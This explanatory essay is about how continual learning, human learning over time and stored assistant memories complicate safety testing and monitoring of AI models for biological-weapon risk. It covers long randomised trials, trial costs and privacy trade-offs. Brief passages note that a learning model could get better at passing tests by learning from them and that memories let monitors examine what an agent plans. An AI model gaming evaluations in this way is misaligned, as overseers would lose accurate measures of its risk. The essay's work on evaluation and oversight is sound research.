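Filtering training data would lose much of its value if the model could keep learning after release, because it could then learn the missing subject. A fixed model can also receive new material, but the essay argues that it can absorb and combine only a limited amount in its context window. A model that learned continually might take in a whole field, and the person would no longer have to supply the right page each time. Developers could filter what the model learned in use, but judging each piece as it arrived would be harder than checking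 a complete set of training documents. Filtering would be easier if the model stored what it learned as text, which a filter could inspect.

Test results would also become less reliable if a model's weights kept changing. Fazl Barez, writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, gives the example of a test of whether a model can meaningfully help with a biological weapon. The result would describe the model less and less well as the weights changed. Later learning could also weaken the model's training to refuse harmful requests, because that training is stored in the same weights. Many people who object to a refusal have a good reason for asking, and a model that learned from their objections might gradually refuse less. Constant testing wouldn't entirely solve the problem, because the model could get better at passing the tests by learning from them.

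Pacchiardi and colleagues want testers to study how a system's abilities and tendencies change with experience, instead of testing it only once, at release. They propose putting copies of the system through long simulated histories with different users. Testers would switch off learning at intervals, run a set of tests and then let the history continue. The results would show what kinds of behaviour the system can develop and how often. Testers could also use the results to train a second program to predict how a system already in use will change, so that its developer could step in early.

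Testing a system on simulated histories may not work. Two almost identical histories could lead to very different behaviour, just as tiny differences in today's weather can change next month's. A system could also behave well in every simulated history and still have a harmful pattern that only an unusual history would bring out. Tests can therefore prove that a danger exists, with even one bad history, but can't rule it out. Pacchiardi and colleagues don't know how serious these obstacles are for real systems, and want testers to find out, starting with the assistants people already use.

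Many of those assistants already store notes between conversations. Barez, unlike Pacchiardi and colleagues, doesn't count this as continual learning, because a developer can delete a harmful document from an assistant's memory but nobody can reliably remove a harmful lesson from its weights. An assistant with fixed weights and stored notes therefore keeps more of the safety benefit than one whose weights change. However, testing it with an empty memory doesn't show how it will behave after six months of the potter's notes.

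### Testing the person and the model together

A person who learns creates a similar problem for testers even if the assistant has no memory. Pacchiardi and colleagues treat users as part of the system's environment. For a weapon project, though, the relevant ability is that of the person and the model together. Because the person changes, a test at release can't show what the two will manage after months of practice.

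Expert testers can estimate the best advice a model is able to give, because they already ask the well-informed questions that a beginner might learn to ask later. With fixed weights, that limit stays the same however much the user learns. But the estimate may be too low, because a determined user has months to question the model and testers have only days. Testing also doesn't show how many beginners would get near the limit, or whether they could carry out the advice.

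To find that out, researchers would have to follow the same people for months, which few studies do. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a review, finds that almost nothing measures whether a person and an AI system get better together over time. *Out of sync* (2026), which followed teams with an AI teammate for five weeks, cites research suggesting that experiments underestimate such partnerships when people can't learn from repeated use.

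A trial could randomly assign beginners to use either a model or ordinary sources on a harmless six-month project. Each month, everyone would also attempt a new task of similar difficulty, and people with the model would do one version with it and one without. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) recommends this sort of check for separating what a person has learned from what the person and model achieve together. The researchers would also run the model alone to see whether the pair does better than either the person or the model alone. They would have to keep the same model throughout, or record every change, to avoid mistaking the effects of a new release for human learning.

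Suppose the success rate for people with books rises from 10% in the first month to 50% in the sixth, while the rate for people with the model rises from 20% to 60%. The uplift is ten percentage points in both months, so a short trial would have measured it correctly, though it would have missed how much both groups improved. If the model group instead reached 70%, the uplift would have doubled to twenty points and the short trial would have missed half of it. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth for laboratory work. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as the main label for such studies because the word doesn't specify what they are estimating. Researchers running a long trial would need to decide beforehand whether they meant uplift in the first month, in the last month, or in the time people took to succeed.

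Long trials have practical problems too. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, point out that participants drop out and may behave differently when they know researchers are recording their conversations. Volunteers may also differ from people who decline to take part. The chatbot trials they describe lasted three to twelve weeks and mostly concerned feelings and relationships. A participant in that kind of trial needs only a phone, whereas a laboratory trial needs benches, equipment and supervision.

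The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, so the two trials a year that Righetti wants would cost $3.8 million at that price. His post for METR compares the cost of one trial with that of two well-known sets of biology test questions, estimated at $0.4 million and $2.9 million. He thinks finding capable people to run the trials is harder than paying for them, and that the trials will get quicker with experience. Between trials, companies would keep using written tests for each new model, and the trials would show how far to trust those tests.

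Most of a trial's cost is fixed, so adding another model is fairly cheap. Adding months probably costs more, because researchers have to pay participants and keep the laboratory open. Companies would also have replaced the tested models by the time a six-month trial published its results, although the findings about how people learn would stay relevant for longer. Righetti mentions a possible remedy, a continuous trial that keeps recruiting people as new models come out.

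He limits the proposal to releases that a company can at least partly reverse. If a trial finds that a hosted model is more dangerous than expected, the company can tighten its safeguards. A few months of extra risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. A trial started after release could only measure the damage, so the evidence for those models has to be gathered before release.

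### Stored memory as a record for the provider

A person who relies on the assistant's memory for a long project leaves the company a record of it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* counts readable memories as a safety benefit because they give a monitoring program more to examine. The essay focuses mainly on what an AI agent might be planning, but the same memories could reveal what its user is planning.

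This could matter because a single question often reveals little. If the potter asks about drying times in March, shrinkage in April and kiln temperatures in June, the three questions together show that someone is making bowls. The Frontier Model Forum's brief describes monitoring in which a company looks for suspicious patterns in a person's use over time, even when no single prompt has set off a filter. Such a pattern would be easier to spot in a summary the assistant has already written than in thousands of separate messages.

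The brief also warns that it is hard to define a suspicious pattern without violating users' privacy or flagging harmless research. Suppose, for example, that ten of a company's ten million users want a weapon, and a monitoring program flags all ten and one in a thousand of everyone else. It would flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one in a thousand flagged users would want a weapon. Many of the rest would presumably be biologists and students doing ordinary work.

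Someone would then have to read their records, and an assistant's memory may include a person's health, family and unpublished research as well as their project. People who know this may switch memory off or stop asking legitimate questions, so the assistant would be less useful to them and the company would have less to review. The company could reduce the intrusion by having software check the records first and showing staff only the relevant parts, but it would still be searching the private notes of millions of people to find a few. It would also see only what people typed into its own service, and a careful person may keep their best records on paper.
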